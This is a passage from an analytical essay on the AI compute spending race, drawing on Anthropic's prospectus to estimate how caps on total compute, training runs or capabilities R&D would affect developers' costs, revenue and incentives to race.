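The revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters come from the amended prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figures are unaudited. The $10 billion for compute comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), and the remaining entries are derived from the half-year totals. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it is a non-cash charge for the rising value of notes that convert into its shares.

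Anthropic gives two main reasons for the third-quarter operating loss. One was a $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations, which again involved no cash. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a price Anthropic calls significantly higher than in its multi-year contracts.

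Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but it turned to short-term suppliers when customers wanted more than it had, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company says a lack of compute has limited its growth, and Google also reports more demand for its data centres than it can meet.

Comparing consecutive quarters gives a rough idea of how much revenue additional compute brought in. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic spent about $2.2 billion more on compute and took in $6.8 billion more revenue, or a little over $3 for each extra dollar spent. Between the second and third, it spent about $4.4 billion more and took in $5.4 billion more, or about $1.20 for each extra dollar. Anthropic seems to have moved closer to the point at which a lab in the spending contest stops expanding, where an extra dollar of compute brings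 in only one dollar of revenue.

That comparison could understate or overstate what compute earns. Some of the added compute went into research whose revenue will come later, and the short-term machines were unusually expensive, so well-planned compute may earn more than $1.20. But some of the revenue might have come without any new machines, and Anthropic must pay resellers out of its revenue.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

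Anthropic's promised purchases and leases add up to about $895.4 billion, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Almost all of that money is for computing power and the infrastructure behind it. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments therefore average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. The remainder, which runs to 2045 according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), averages $30 billion a year.

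The lower figure after 2030 reflects only how far ahead Anthropic has signed contracts. Anthropic already expects to pay another $125–150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion to the chipmaker AMD. The total excludes those deals because they don't fix a dollar amount.

The listing has made these sums easier to cover. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion from a public share sale and $26 billion from a private one, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic would then have about $239 billion, before fees and any spending since September, which is more than three times its payments for the first year. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell compute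 or make the chips for it, so part of their money will come back to them as sales.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is already profitable for most purposes, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners quoted by Hindustan Times, expects one or two more profitable quarters and then a return to losses. They can both be right, because most of the promised payments have yet to begin. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that if the data centres open late, Anthropic cannot serve its customers, and if they open on time but customers come late, it pays for idle machines.

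### Which game the accounts fit

The accounts show that the revenue at stake in the spending race is growing, not fixed. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Revenue also grew at the cloud businesses that rent compute to AI developers and other customers, by 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon Web Services.

Some of that growth is circular, because Anthropic pays cloud companies with money from investors that include those same companies. The three cloud businesses together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Even if Anthropic's entire $10 billion compute bill had gone to them, it would account for only about a quarter of the increase. OpenAI also rents nearly all its compute, and its payments could account for a good deal more.

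Counting only the business of serving customers, additional compute appears to pay for itself. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, or 66 cents after also paying partner fees and marketing. The number of customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to more than 11,900 in September. Existing customers together spent about nine times as much as before, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

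Research spending is more like a contest. More than 80% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so if it stopped producing new ones, it would soon have little that customers wanted to pay for. According to Yeni Şafak, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead for long. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Free models whose performance trails by about four months also put pressure on prices. When each developer must replace its best model twice a year because the others do, much of their research spending cancels out, although better models are also put to new uses.

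Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to better models from OpenAI and others. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. That suggests customers do move between developers, but also that a developer can lose some to rivals and still grow very fast. The growing-market version of the game, in which racing produces both additional sales and some waste, therefore describes the developers best. A cap could still save them money, but if it limited inference, they would lose profitable sales for as long as the shortage lasts.

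The evidence of overbuilding is weaker. Heavy capital spending turns free cash flow negative whether or not the machines eventually pay for themselves. Today's compute shortage doesn't show that customers will fill the data centres planned for 2030, so a company that is short of compute now may still have committed to buying too much for later.

Investors' alarm could be the shared harm that turns the spending race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, Amazon's 7% and Meta's 6%, according to Business Standard. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which still had positive cash flow and had kept its spending in check, ended the day down only 0.2%. Slower growth in search advertising also hurt Alphabet, so spending may not explain its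 whole fall. The comparison still suggests that investors punished the companies that overspent more than the one that held back, which gives each company its own reason to spend less, even without an agreement.

### If revenue growth halves

Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, according to Observer. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow roughly 75% a year to reach the middle of that range. Suppose it grows at half that rate, 37.5%, while its payments for compute stay as promised. Suppose also that the payments due after September 2027 are the same each year, and that its other costs, such as salaries and resellers' fees, take a third of revenue, about the same share as in the third quarter without the donation charge.

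| Year to September | Payments for compute | Revenue at half the forecast growth | Balance at half growth | Balance if revenue stays at $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $70 billion | $83 billion | −$15 billion | −$25 billion |
| 2028 | $116 billion | $114 billion | −$40 billion | −$71 billion |
| 2029 | $116 billion | $156 billion | −$12 billion | −$71 billion |
| 2030 | $116 billion | $215 billion | $27 billion | −$71 billion |

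If revenue growth halved, Anthropic would use up about $67 billion by September 2029 before it began to recover. Its $239 billion in cash is more than three times that, and even the money it had before the listing would have been enough. If revenue stopped growing, the cash would last almost exactly until September 2030, but without the listing it would have run out in the first half of 2029.

These results are better for Anthropic than comparing $895 billion with its revenue alone suggests, but they depend on favourable assumptions. Anthropic would have to keep up with its rivals without contracting for more compute before 2030, and thezvi expects it to need more. A price war could also raise its other costs as a share of revenue. However, the forecast is cautious by recent standards, because another year of growth at the third quarter's rate would more than quadruple revenue.

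Anthropic can also leave the SpaceXAI deal during 2027. If the deal is part of the $895 billion, as Hindustan Times' breakdown implies, leaving would save about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as the shortfall in the worst year of the halved-growth case. SpaceXAI, the developer that owns the machines, would lose the same amount of revenue.

Alphabet, by contrast, could keep paying for its data centres even if growth at Google Cloud halved from 103% to about 52%, though it would disappoint shareholders and take on more debt. A year later, Google Cloud would take in about $47 billion a quarter instead of $62 billion. The shortfall of about $16 billion equals about an eighth of Alphabet's current quarterly revenue, and advertising alone brought in $82 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic, which earns substantially all its revenue from AI, has no second business to draw on.

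Alphabet owns its machines, but it can't simply stop building when demand weakens, either. At the end of September it had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and it had a further $152 billion in leases not yet begun and similar obligations. It can still cut orders beyond those commitments.

### If lenders and shareholders stop funding losses

If demand instead holds up but nobody will lend to AI companies or buy new shares in them, the companies with profitable parents would have to cut capex to the cash their businesses generate. Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion in the third quarter, or $169 billion a year at that pace. It would have to spend about 15% less than the $200 billion it plans for 2026, or use its reserves. Meta's operations generated cash at a pace of $131 billion a year in the same quarter, slightly below its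 planned capex. Both companies could stay in the race, but they would have to give up the large spending increases they expect for 2027.

A developer without such a parent depends on when it last raised money. Anthropic now has enough to get through several bad years. A company with the same revenue, contracts and halved growth but only $30 billion in the bank would use up half of that by September 2027 and the rest by about February 2028. Strong demand for its models in later years would not help it pay bills due earlier.

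Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. Credit matters to the company even when it needs no loan itself, because several of its suppliers must raise money before they can provide what they have promised. The Standard reports that Anthropic's list of risks includes partners who cannot fund their chip purchases. Nscale, a cloud company, bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered. Either side can cancel most of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, another cloud company, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time. In a credit crisis, Anthropic might therefore owe less than the headline figure, but it would also have fewer machines than planned, which would limit its growth even without a compute cap.

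Weak returns and scarce credit would probably occur at the same time, since disappointing revenue is a likely reason for investors to leave. The International Monetary Fund, quoted in Yeni Şafak, warns of a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and companies never receive the revenue they promised each other. Google and Amazon would suffer from all three if Anthropic failed, because each owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price and expects more than $100 billion from its contracts with Anthropic.

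### Why a rich developer may prefer to wait

A weak developer that is short of money has good reason to want a cap, but a strong one may have reason to refuse because its rivals could go bankrupt. In the spending contest for a fixed prize of $1,600 billion, four racing labs keep $100 billion each, and a cap that halves their spending raises this to $250 billion. If one lab goes bankrupt and the other three continue to race, each survivor keeps $178 billion, which is still less than under the cap. If two go bankrupt, the remaining two keep $400 billion each, which is more than under the cap.

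The strong lab's choice also depends on how long it would have to wait. If those profits are yearly amounts and two rivals will fail at some point in the next ten years, the strong lab earns $100 billion a year until they fail and $400 billion a year afterwards. If it instead signs a cap now that keeps all four labs in business, it earns $250 billion a year throughout. Over the ten years, waiting earns more if the rivals fail within the first five. A lab that worries about failing itself, or thinks that governments and suppliers will rescue the others, would need them to fail sooner.

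The accounts don't show whether any of the companies reasons this way. Google and Amazon have the least to gain from Anthropic failing, because they would lose a customer and an investment along with a competitor. Meta did not take part in Anthropic's private share sale and isn't among its large suppliers, so it has less to lose if Anthropic fails. But if a developer went bankrupt, the owner of its rented data centre would look for a new tenant, perhaps at a lower price, and a newcomer with lower costs could take the failed developer's place.

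A cap agreed during a crisis would also give the weak developer little direct help, because that developer would already be growing more slowly than the cap allowed. The cap would help it only by holding back richer companies, and they would object for that reason.

A crisis would have to cut spending deeply before the example cap of 58% growth a year stopped restricting developers. Suppose a company that owns its machines went from 50 units of compute to 100 last year. With chips improving by 49% a year for the same money, repeating last year's spending would add about 75 units. The cap allows 58, so the company would have to spend 22% less than last year to stay within it. If its compute had quadrupled instead, from 25 units to 100, it would have to spend 48% less.

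Alphabet's 15% reduction is smaller than either figure, so a cap could still limit the company after outside funding stopped. If a worse crisis led all the companies to halve their spending, the cap would save none of them any money in its first year. A cap would protect developers more if they agreed on it while money was still plentiful, before they knew which of them would run short, but that is when the shortage of compute makes growth most profitable.

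### How existing contracts limit the savings

Much of Anthropic's compute comes under take-or-pay contracts like the ones with Amazon and Google, so a cap could stop it from using machines it must pay for anyway. Yeni Şafak puts the amount Anthropic owes regardless of business conditions at $417 billion or more. Tom's Hardware lists exits in the large contracts for events such as a supplier's breach or late delivery, but not for a new legal limit on compute.

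If a cap took effect at the start of 2027 and Anthropic used every exit right it has, it could leave the SpaceXAI deal completely by about the end of June, 90 days after the last initial period expires. At full price, that would save about $9 billion between July and September 2027, or 13% of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September.

Compute rented at short notice is easier to give up. Anthropic could save up to $5 billion a quarter by not replacing the compute it rented in the third quarter, if it would otherwise still need that much. But it rented those machines because customers were waiting, so giving them up during a shortage would also lose revenue. If Anthropic has a surplus, it still has to pay under its contracts.

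Subletting would recover some of the money. SpaceXAI found a tenant easily because Anthropic was free to grow. But a cap on all frontier developers would leave several of them with surplus machines at once and bar the others from renting them. Those with a surplus would have to rent to smaller companies and ordinary businesses, probably at a much lower price.

Most of the savings would have to come from contracts that developers haven't signed yet. Because Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, a cap that began to shape its orders in January 2027 wouldn't affect most of its bills until 2028. The obvious places to look for savings are the additional Google chips, due between 2028 and 2031, and the AMD deal, although that deal's terms already limit how far Anthropic can withdraw.

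A government could speed things up by releasing developers from their contracts when it imposed the cap. Suppliers would then lose payments they had counted on, such as the roughly $161 billion in rent that Broadcom expects from Anthropic. Those that had borrowed to buy chips might be unable to repay their lenders, which could cause a credit crisis among suppliers even though the cap was meant to protect developers from one.

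## Decide what the cap limits and estimate what it would save

A cap saves a developer money only if it stops the developer from buying compute, and it costs the developer revenue if that compute would have served customers. Both effects depend on whether the cap counts all the compute a developer uses, only its largest training run, or only its capabilities R&D compute. The waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed would limit none of these, since it only delays the use of new models.

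### All the compute a developer uses

A limit on all compute saves developers the most money because it covers every machine, whatever they use it for. But it also takes away machines that earn money.

According to Anthropic's accounts, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so an extra dollar of compute had to bring in about $1.23 to break even. The compute Anthropic added in the second quarter brought in a little over $3 of revenue per dollar spent, and the compute added in the third quarter brought in about $1.20. A cap that blocked the second-quarter expansion would have cost Anthropic far more than it saved, while one that blocked the third-quarter expansion would have roughly broken even. Anthropic would have lost somewhat less if the same cap had also held back its rivals, because it would have kept some customers who would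 otherwise have left for them.

Capping a developer's total compute does not stop it from racing on research. Epoch AI expects that even if the total grows more slowly, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because the developer can give them a larger share of its compute. Suppose the final run takes 5% of the total, which is roughly what OpenAI's figures imply. If the total grows by 58% a year and the run grows fivefold, the run takes 16% of the total after one year and 50% after two. The developer has to take that extra share from experiments or from serving customers. If it fears falling behind and takes compute from customers, it could end up in the same research race with less revenue to pay for it.

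Banning new data centres would limit compute even more bluntly. The Institute for Progress objects that a ban, besides slowing AI research, would prevent people from using new computing capacity on other problems. A cap on frontier developers alone would avoid that problem. Epoch AI puts the world's capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and much of the resulting compute goes to users other than those developers. The developers' bills could therefore fall while Amazon and Google kept building data centres for everyone else.

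### Only the largest training run

The early proposal to limit growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58%, applied to training runs. It allowed runs of 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and would have raised the limit every year until 2050. The limit for 2026 would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 80 times as much, and the schedule would not allow a run of that size until 2036. A usable version would have to start from the size of today's runs.

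Suppose a developer's largest run costs $500 million today and the limit lets the number of operations it uses grow by 58% a year. After three years, the largest run would use 3.98 times as many operations. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured, a dollar would buy 3.31 times as many operations. The cost of the run would therefore rise by a factor of 3.98 / 3.31, or about 1.2, to roughly $600 million. If operations instead grew fivefold each year, the run would use 125 times as many and its cost would rise by a factor of 125 / 3.31, or about 38, to roughly $19 billion.

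Training costs have risen more slowly than that. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate equal to a 23-fold rise every three years. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly eightfold every three years.

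| Assumption | Growth in cost over three years | Cost of the run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 58% a year | 1.2-fold | $0.6 billion |
| No limit, costs rise as they have since GPT-4 | 8-fold | $4 billion |
| No limit, costs double every eight months | 23-fold | $11 billion |
| No limit, fivefold growth in operations | 38-fold | $19 billion |

The limit would therefore save about $3 billion to $18 billion on the largest run in the third year. The lower figure is more plausible if developers continue as they have since 2023, though outsiders know little about the most recent runs. Anthropic has promised to pay an average of $116 billion a year for compute from late 2027, and the saving would be 3% to 16% of a bill that size.

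The estimate assumes that the price of renting compute falls as fast as the price of chips. That may be wrong while compute is scarce, as Anthropic found when it rented at short notice. Chip prices also fall in steps, when buyers move to a new generation, and some developers pay less than others. Epoch AI notes that some custom chips, such as Google's, deliver more performance per dollar than Nvidia's because Nvidia charges a high margin. The estimate also leaves out the revenue a developer would lose if the limited run produced a weaker model.

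Most importantly, it ignores what the developer does with the money it saves. Epoch AI points out that developers can also improve a model with compute outside the main run, for example by training it on another model's outputs. Extra reasoning training also tends to improve a model more per operation than other refinements do. A developer that could not enlarge its main run would probably do more of this kind of training.

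The savings are larger if the limit covers all research compute. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on it in 2025, about 1.8 times as much as the year before. At that growth rate, spending would reach about $52 billion in 2028. If a limit held growth in operations to 58% a year, spending would reach about $11 billion, saving $41 billion that year. OpenAI would save that money only if it bought fewer machines, and most proposals for limiting research would let it keep the machines.

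### Only capabilities R&D compute

The AI Futures Project's August proposal sets minimum shares for outside customers and for published safety research, which leaves about 5% for capabilities R&D. In November, two of its researchers turned this round and proposed a maximum share for capabilities R&D. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to disclose regularly how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor to verify the disclosure. The company would then move compute from capabilities R&D to other uses. Their example of a company before and after the change looks like this:

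| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not raise capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities R&D here also includes producing training data and running AI systems that help with experiments or training. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems doing AI research make progress much faster. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

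Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a layered design with a hard cap on the R&D compute each company may use in a year. Below the cap, companies pay a progressive tax that starts at a level high enough to spare small developers. A separate limit on single training runs stops a company from using its whole allowance on one run, and it is harder to evade because a very large run is difficult to disguise. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely.

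Calero prefers caps for dangers that appear suddenly and taxes for harms that grow gradually. The hard cap could save developers money, but in a contest for a fixed prize the tax would slow them down without saving them money.

Chipmakers could build a similar restriction into the chips themselves. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers to stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Developers would keep their customers and still have to buy chips to serve them.

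How much a limit on research hurts a developer depends on how much it slows the improvement of the developer's models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as another might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because running more research in parallel doesn't speed it up proportionally. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities R&D compute falls by a factor of 3.4. If Parrack's relation also holds for cuts, research would continue at a little over half its former speed.

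*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simpler rule for a cap on growth. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete and predicts that this length will grow half as fast if compute does. OpenAI's total compute has been quadrupling each year, which is growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If the rule also holds for larger cuts, limiting growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would triple the time this length takes to double.

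Developers might not lose much revenue if they all improve their models more slowly. Customers now switch when a rival releases a new model, and there would be fewer new models to switch to. Free models from China might catch up and force prices down, but their developers rely partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. It also predicts that American developers would lose some revenue from a slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese developers.

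### Turning research compute into revenue

Unlike the other two limits, a limit on capabilities R&D improves a developer's accounts by raising revenue while capital expenditure stays the same. The developer keeps paying for the same machines but uses more of them to serve customers.

Suppose Anthropic moved 32% of its compute from research to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example. If its compute bill were $10 billion a quarter, it would be moving $3.2 billion of compute. If each dollar of that compute brought in $1.20, the low figure from the third quarter, revenue would rise by about $3.8 billion. Anthropic would keep about $3.1 billion after partner fees and marketing, enough to turn its operating loss of $0.6 billion into a profit of $2.5 billion. It could do this without getting out of any take-or-pay contracts, which are the main obstacle to saving money by buying less compute.

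The gain depends on finding customers for the extra capacity. If every developer went from 19% to 51%, the supply of inference would be about 2.7 times as large, and total revenue would rise only if prices fell by less than 63%. That seems achievable while customers are waiting for compute. If demand is already weak, prices could fall further, and the developers might all earn less.

Reallocation therefore brings in cash quickly, from machines the developer already has, if lenders withdraw but customers keep coming. It brings in little if returns disappoint, and the developer then needs to cut its orders instead. A limit on all compute would force such cuts, though too late to help with contracts already signed.

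A maximum share also gives developers a reason to buy more machines. Under a 15% cap, a developer that wants one more unit of capabilities R&D compute must add about 6.7 units in total. If the other 5.7 units nearly pay for themselves, it will buy them, and developers racing in research will end up racing to expand total capacity. Limiting the amount of capabilities R&D compute instead of its share, as Calero does, avoids this because buying machines for customers does not raise the limit.

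Safety requirements also reduce the gain. The AI Futures Project wants developers to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety, which would be $2.5 billion of a $10 billion quarterly bill. It would start with a smaller minimum, such as 5%, or $0.5 billion. It also wants companies to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings, so that nobody gains an advantage by disguising capabilities research as safety work. A developer would therefore be unlikely to earn the money back.

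### Where the rivalry goes instead

If developers can't outspend each other on compute, they may try to outspend each other on researchers' pay. How much of the saving this would use up depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute.

In the earlier example, four labs compete for $1,600 billion and each spends $300 billion in total. If a lab's performance equals its compute to the power ¾ multiplied by its spending on researchers to the power ¼, each lab spends $225 billion on compute and $75 billion on researchers. If a cap then halves every lab's compute, each still spends $75 billion on researchers, because the return on another dollar of pay depends only on the lab's share of sales and on what it already pays. Each lab therefore saves the full $112.5 billion cut from its compute spending. The result is the same if the number of researchers is fixed and the labs only bid up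 their salaries.

If researchers could replace compute dollar for dollar, each lab would shift all the money it saved on compute to researchers, and the cap would save nothing. The result would probably be closer to the first case, or the savings could be even larger. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so with less of it each researcher may be worth less to the lab, and spending on pay could fall too.

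Developers could also work harder on algorithms to get more capability from each operation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, training runs whose compute grew by 58% a year would improve as much as if their compute grew 5.5-fold a year and algorithms stayed the same. A limit on the final run alone therefore leaves much of the competition in place, while a limit on capabilities R&D compute restrains the experiments developers use to find better algorithms.

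AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to doubt that developers would find better algorithms faster just because they couldn't enlarge their training runs. If their staff could make much more progress on algorithms, they would probably be doing so already. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to serve customers, so money spent on finding them isn't all wasted.

Competition for data is harder to limit. According to ChinaTalk, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. Months later, suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply. A compute cap would not stop developers from paying extra to be first. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data, but mainly to stop them from having outside companies do research computing for them. Developers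 could still bid for expert-written data. But a developer with less compute for training could use less new data and would have more reason to wait for the price to fall.

A cap on spending or on the number of chips would let compute keep growing as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Calero would instead count operations, including those in failed runs, while Larsen and Dean would count hours of chip time, weighted by chip quality. Developers would still want better chips under either rule, but only to make the permitted compute cheaper.

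### Building up before the cap starts

A growth cap gives every developer a reason to expand just before it begins. Under a cap of 58% a year, each extra unit of compute in the base year allows almost four extra units three years later.

Developers that see the cap coming could lose everything they would have gained from it. Suppose the four labs learn that a rule will take effect in one year and, for three years, limit each lab's annual spending to half of what it spent in the base year, the year before the rule starts. A dollar spent in the base year then helps win sales in all four years, and it commits the lab to spending another $1.50 later if it uses its full allowance. In the solution to the four-year contest, each lab spends $480 billion in the base year and $240 billion in each capped year. The total is $1,200 billion, the same as it would have spent by racing at $300 billion a year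 without a cap. If the cap had come as a surprise, each lab would have spent $300 billion in the base year and $150 billion in each capped year, for a total of $750 billion.

The obvious remedy is to base the cap on a year before anyone expected it. That would hurt developers that have grown quickly since, and they would resist it. Anthropic, for example, spent about three times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first. A compromise is to announce the cap at short notice and base it on the current year. Developers that book compute 12 to 18 months ahead could not add much before the year ended, and those that tried would pay the short-term market's high prices.

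Even a cap with a fair starting point can encourage waste later. If each year's limit depends on what the developer used the year before, a developer that cuts back in a bad year also loses part of its allowance for every later year. To protect its allowance, it may keep running machines it doesn't need when it is short of money and should be cutting back. A schedule fixed in advance from a past year's use removes that incentive, because the allowance grows by 58% a year whether the developer uses it or not.

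A maximum share for capabilities R&D needs no base year, but developers can still prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they might generate training data in advance and store it.

### The jump when the cap ends

While a cap holds, the gap between what developers do and what they could do, called an overhang, may widen. If the industry kept building at its old pace while a rule held training runs to 58% growth, after three years developers could train with about 31 times as much compute as the rule allowed. They might race to use it once the rule ended.

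Limiting only training runs also creates what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". Researchers keep improving their methods and apply the improvements all at once when larger runs become legal again. He therefore prefers to limit the compute used for research. This reduces the stock of unused methods, but companies keep their machines. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company freed from its cap could immediately raise the share of its compute spent on capabilities R&D from 19% back to 64%. That would multiply its capabilities R&D compute by 3.4, equivalent to more than two and a half years of growth at 58% a year.

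But the company would have to take those machines away from paying customers. It would lose the revenue from those customers and might break contracts with them. A developer that had come to depend on that revenue would probably move its machines back gradually, unless it expected its rivals to move theirs immediately.

AI Impacts points out that a jump can happen only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way round it. They must also be able to catch up with where they would have been without the cap. Catching up fully is unlikely, because developers learn from each run how to do the next and because better models attract the money and staff for further progress. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a limit that rises gradually instead of one that expires. A growth cap already rises, but at 58% a year it still falls further behind what developers could do. The authority could raise the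 permitted rate in steps before removing the cap. Calero also suggests keeping a rising limit until progress slows for other reasons, so that removing it would cause only a small jump.

A jump means that developers make some of the purchases later instead of never, which still saves them money. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, compute that costs a dollar today will cost about 30 cents in three years, so a developer that then bought everything it had postponed would save about 70% of the price. The saving would be smaller if the cap slowed the improvement of chips. Calero thinks a long cap might do so, because chipmakers learn by producing in volume and would have fewer orders.

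## Read what developers say about racing

Developers would want a cap only if they spend partly because their rivals do, and their financial accounts can't show why they spend. Their executives have talked at length about why, but usually to people they had some reason to please or persuade.

For each statement, it helps to ask who was listening, what the speaker would have to give up to act on it, and what the speaker did next. An executive who tells shareholders that heavy spending is wise may just be defending a budget. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing until everyone else does, so a company could make it just as easily without meaning it. An action that loses the company money or customers is better evidence than such statements.

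### The fear of spending too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told stock analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater for Alphabet than the risk of overinvesting. If the company built too much, he said, the equipment would stay useful for a long time and could serve its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case on the Access podcast in September 2025. He accepted that the boom might be a bubble and said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought spending too little was the greater risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, arrived in three years and Meta had built as if it would take five, he said, the company would be poorly placed for the most important technology of the time.

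Pichai was defending his budget to investors, and Zuckerberg was probably also speaking to researchers whom Meta wanted to hire. Both had reason to sound bold, but their companies then increased spending to match. Alphabet's planned capex for 2026 is nearly four times the roughly $52.5 billion it spent in 2024, and Meta's is nearly twice the roughly $72 billion it spent in 2025. Few people would spend that much to support a claim they didn't believe, so the two men probably meant what they said.

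It is less clear that they feared their rivals. Suppose a developer must decide whether to build before it knows how strong demand will be. If it builds and demand is weak, it wastes $50 billion. If it doesn't build and demand is strong, it misses $200 billion of profit. At a 20% chance of strong demand, the expected loss is $40 billion either way, so building is the better choice if the chance is higher than that.

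Now suppose that $150 billion of the missed profit would have gone to rivals that did build. If all the developers held back together, each would miss only the other $50 billion, so building would be better for the group only if the chance of strong demand were above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, each developer would build if it expected the others to, although on average they would all do better by holding back together. If none of the missed profit would have gone to rivals, holding back together would be no better than holding back alone.

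Pichai and Zuckerberg said that the loss from building too little was large, but they didn't say how much of it would go to rivals. Zuckerberg's worry about being out of position suggests that a good deal would. Pichai's point about reusing the equipment is a reason to build even for a company with no rivals, because reuse makes overbuilding cheaper. The same is true of Zuckerberg's assurance to shareholders in May 2026 that Meta could sell spare capacity. He was also assuming that other companies would be short of compute when Meta had too much. In October 2026, Alphabet and Amazon both told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

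### Why developers say they can't slow down alone

Statements about slowing down deal with rivalry more directly. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *When AI builds itself* says that Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Read literally, that describes an assurance game rather than a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which Anthropic would race even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped.

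However, the condition that everyone can check on everyone else makes the statement ambiguous. In the earlier example with four labs and a fixed prize, a lab that breaks a joint limit earns $340 billion in the first year instead of $250 billion. If its rivals notice and start racing too, it earns $100 billion in the second year, for a total of $440 billion. It would have earned $500 billion by keeping to the limit. A lab that cared only about profit could therefore sincerely expect to slow down under good verification, even though it faces a prisoner's dilemma every year.

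Favaro and Clark also write that the incentive to cheat is "enormous", because a developer that continues while the others pause could take the lead. So they describe Anthropic as a player in an assurance game, but expect at least some rivals to act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. If those rivals think the same of Anthropic, all of them will ask for verification before they slow down.

The statement committed Anthropic to very little. Favaro and Clark think a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone must also decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. None of these arrangements existed in June. Anthropic promised to research them, arrange discussions and take unspecified action to help build the systems a pause would require. It could have paused alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark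 argue that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

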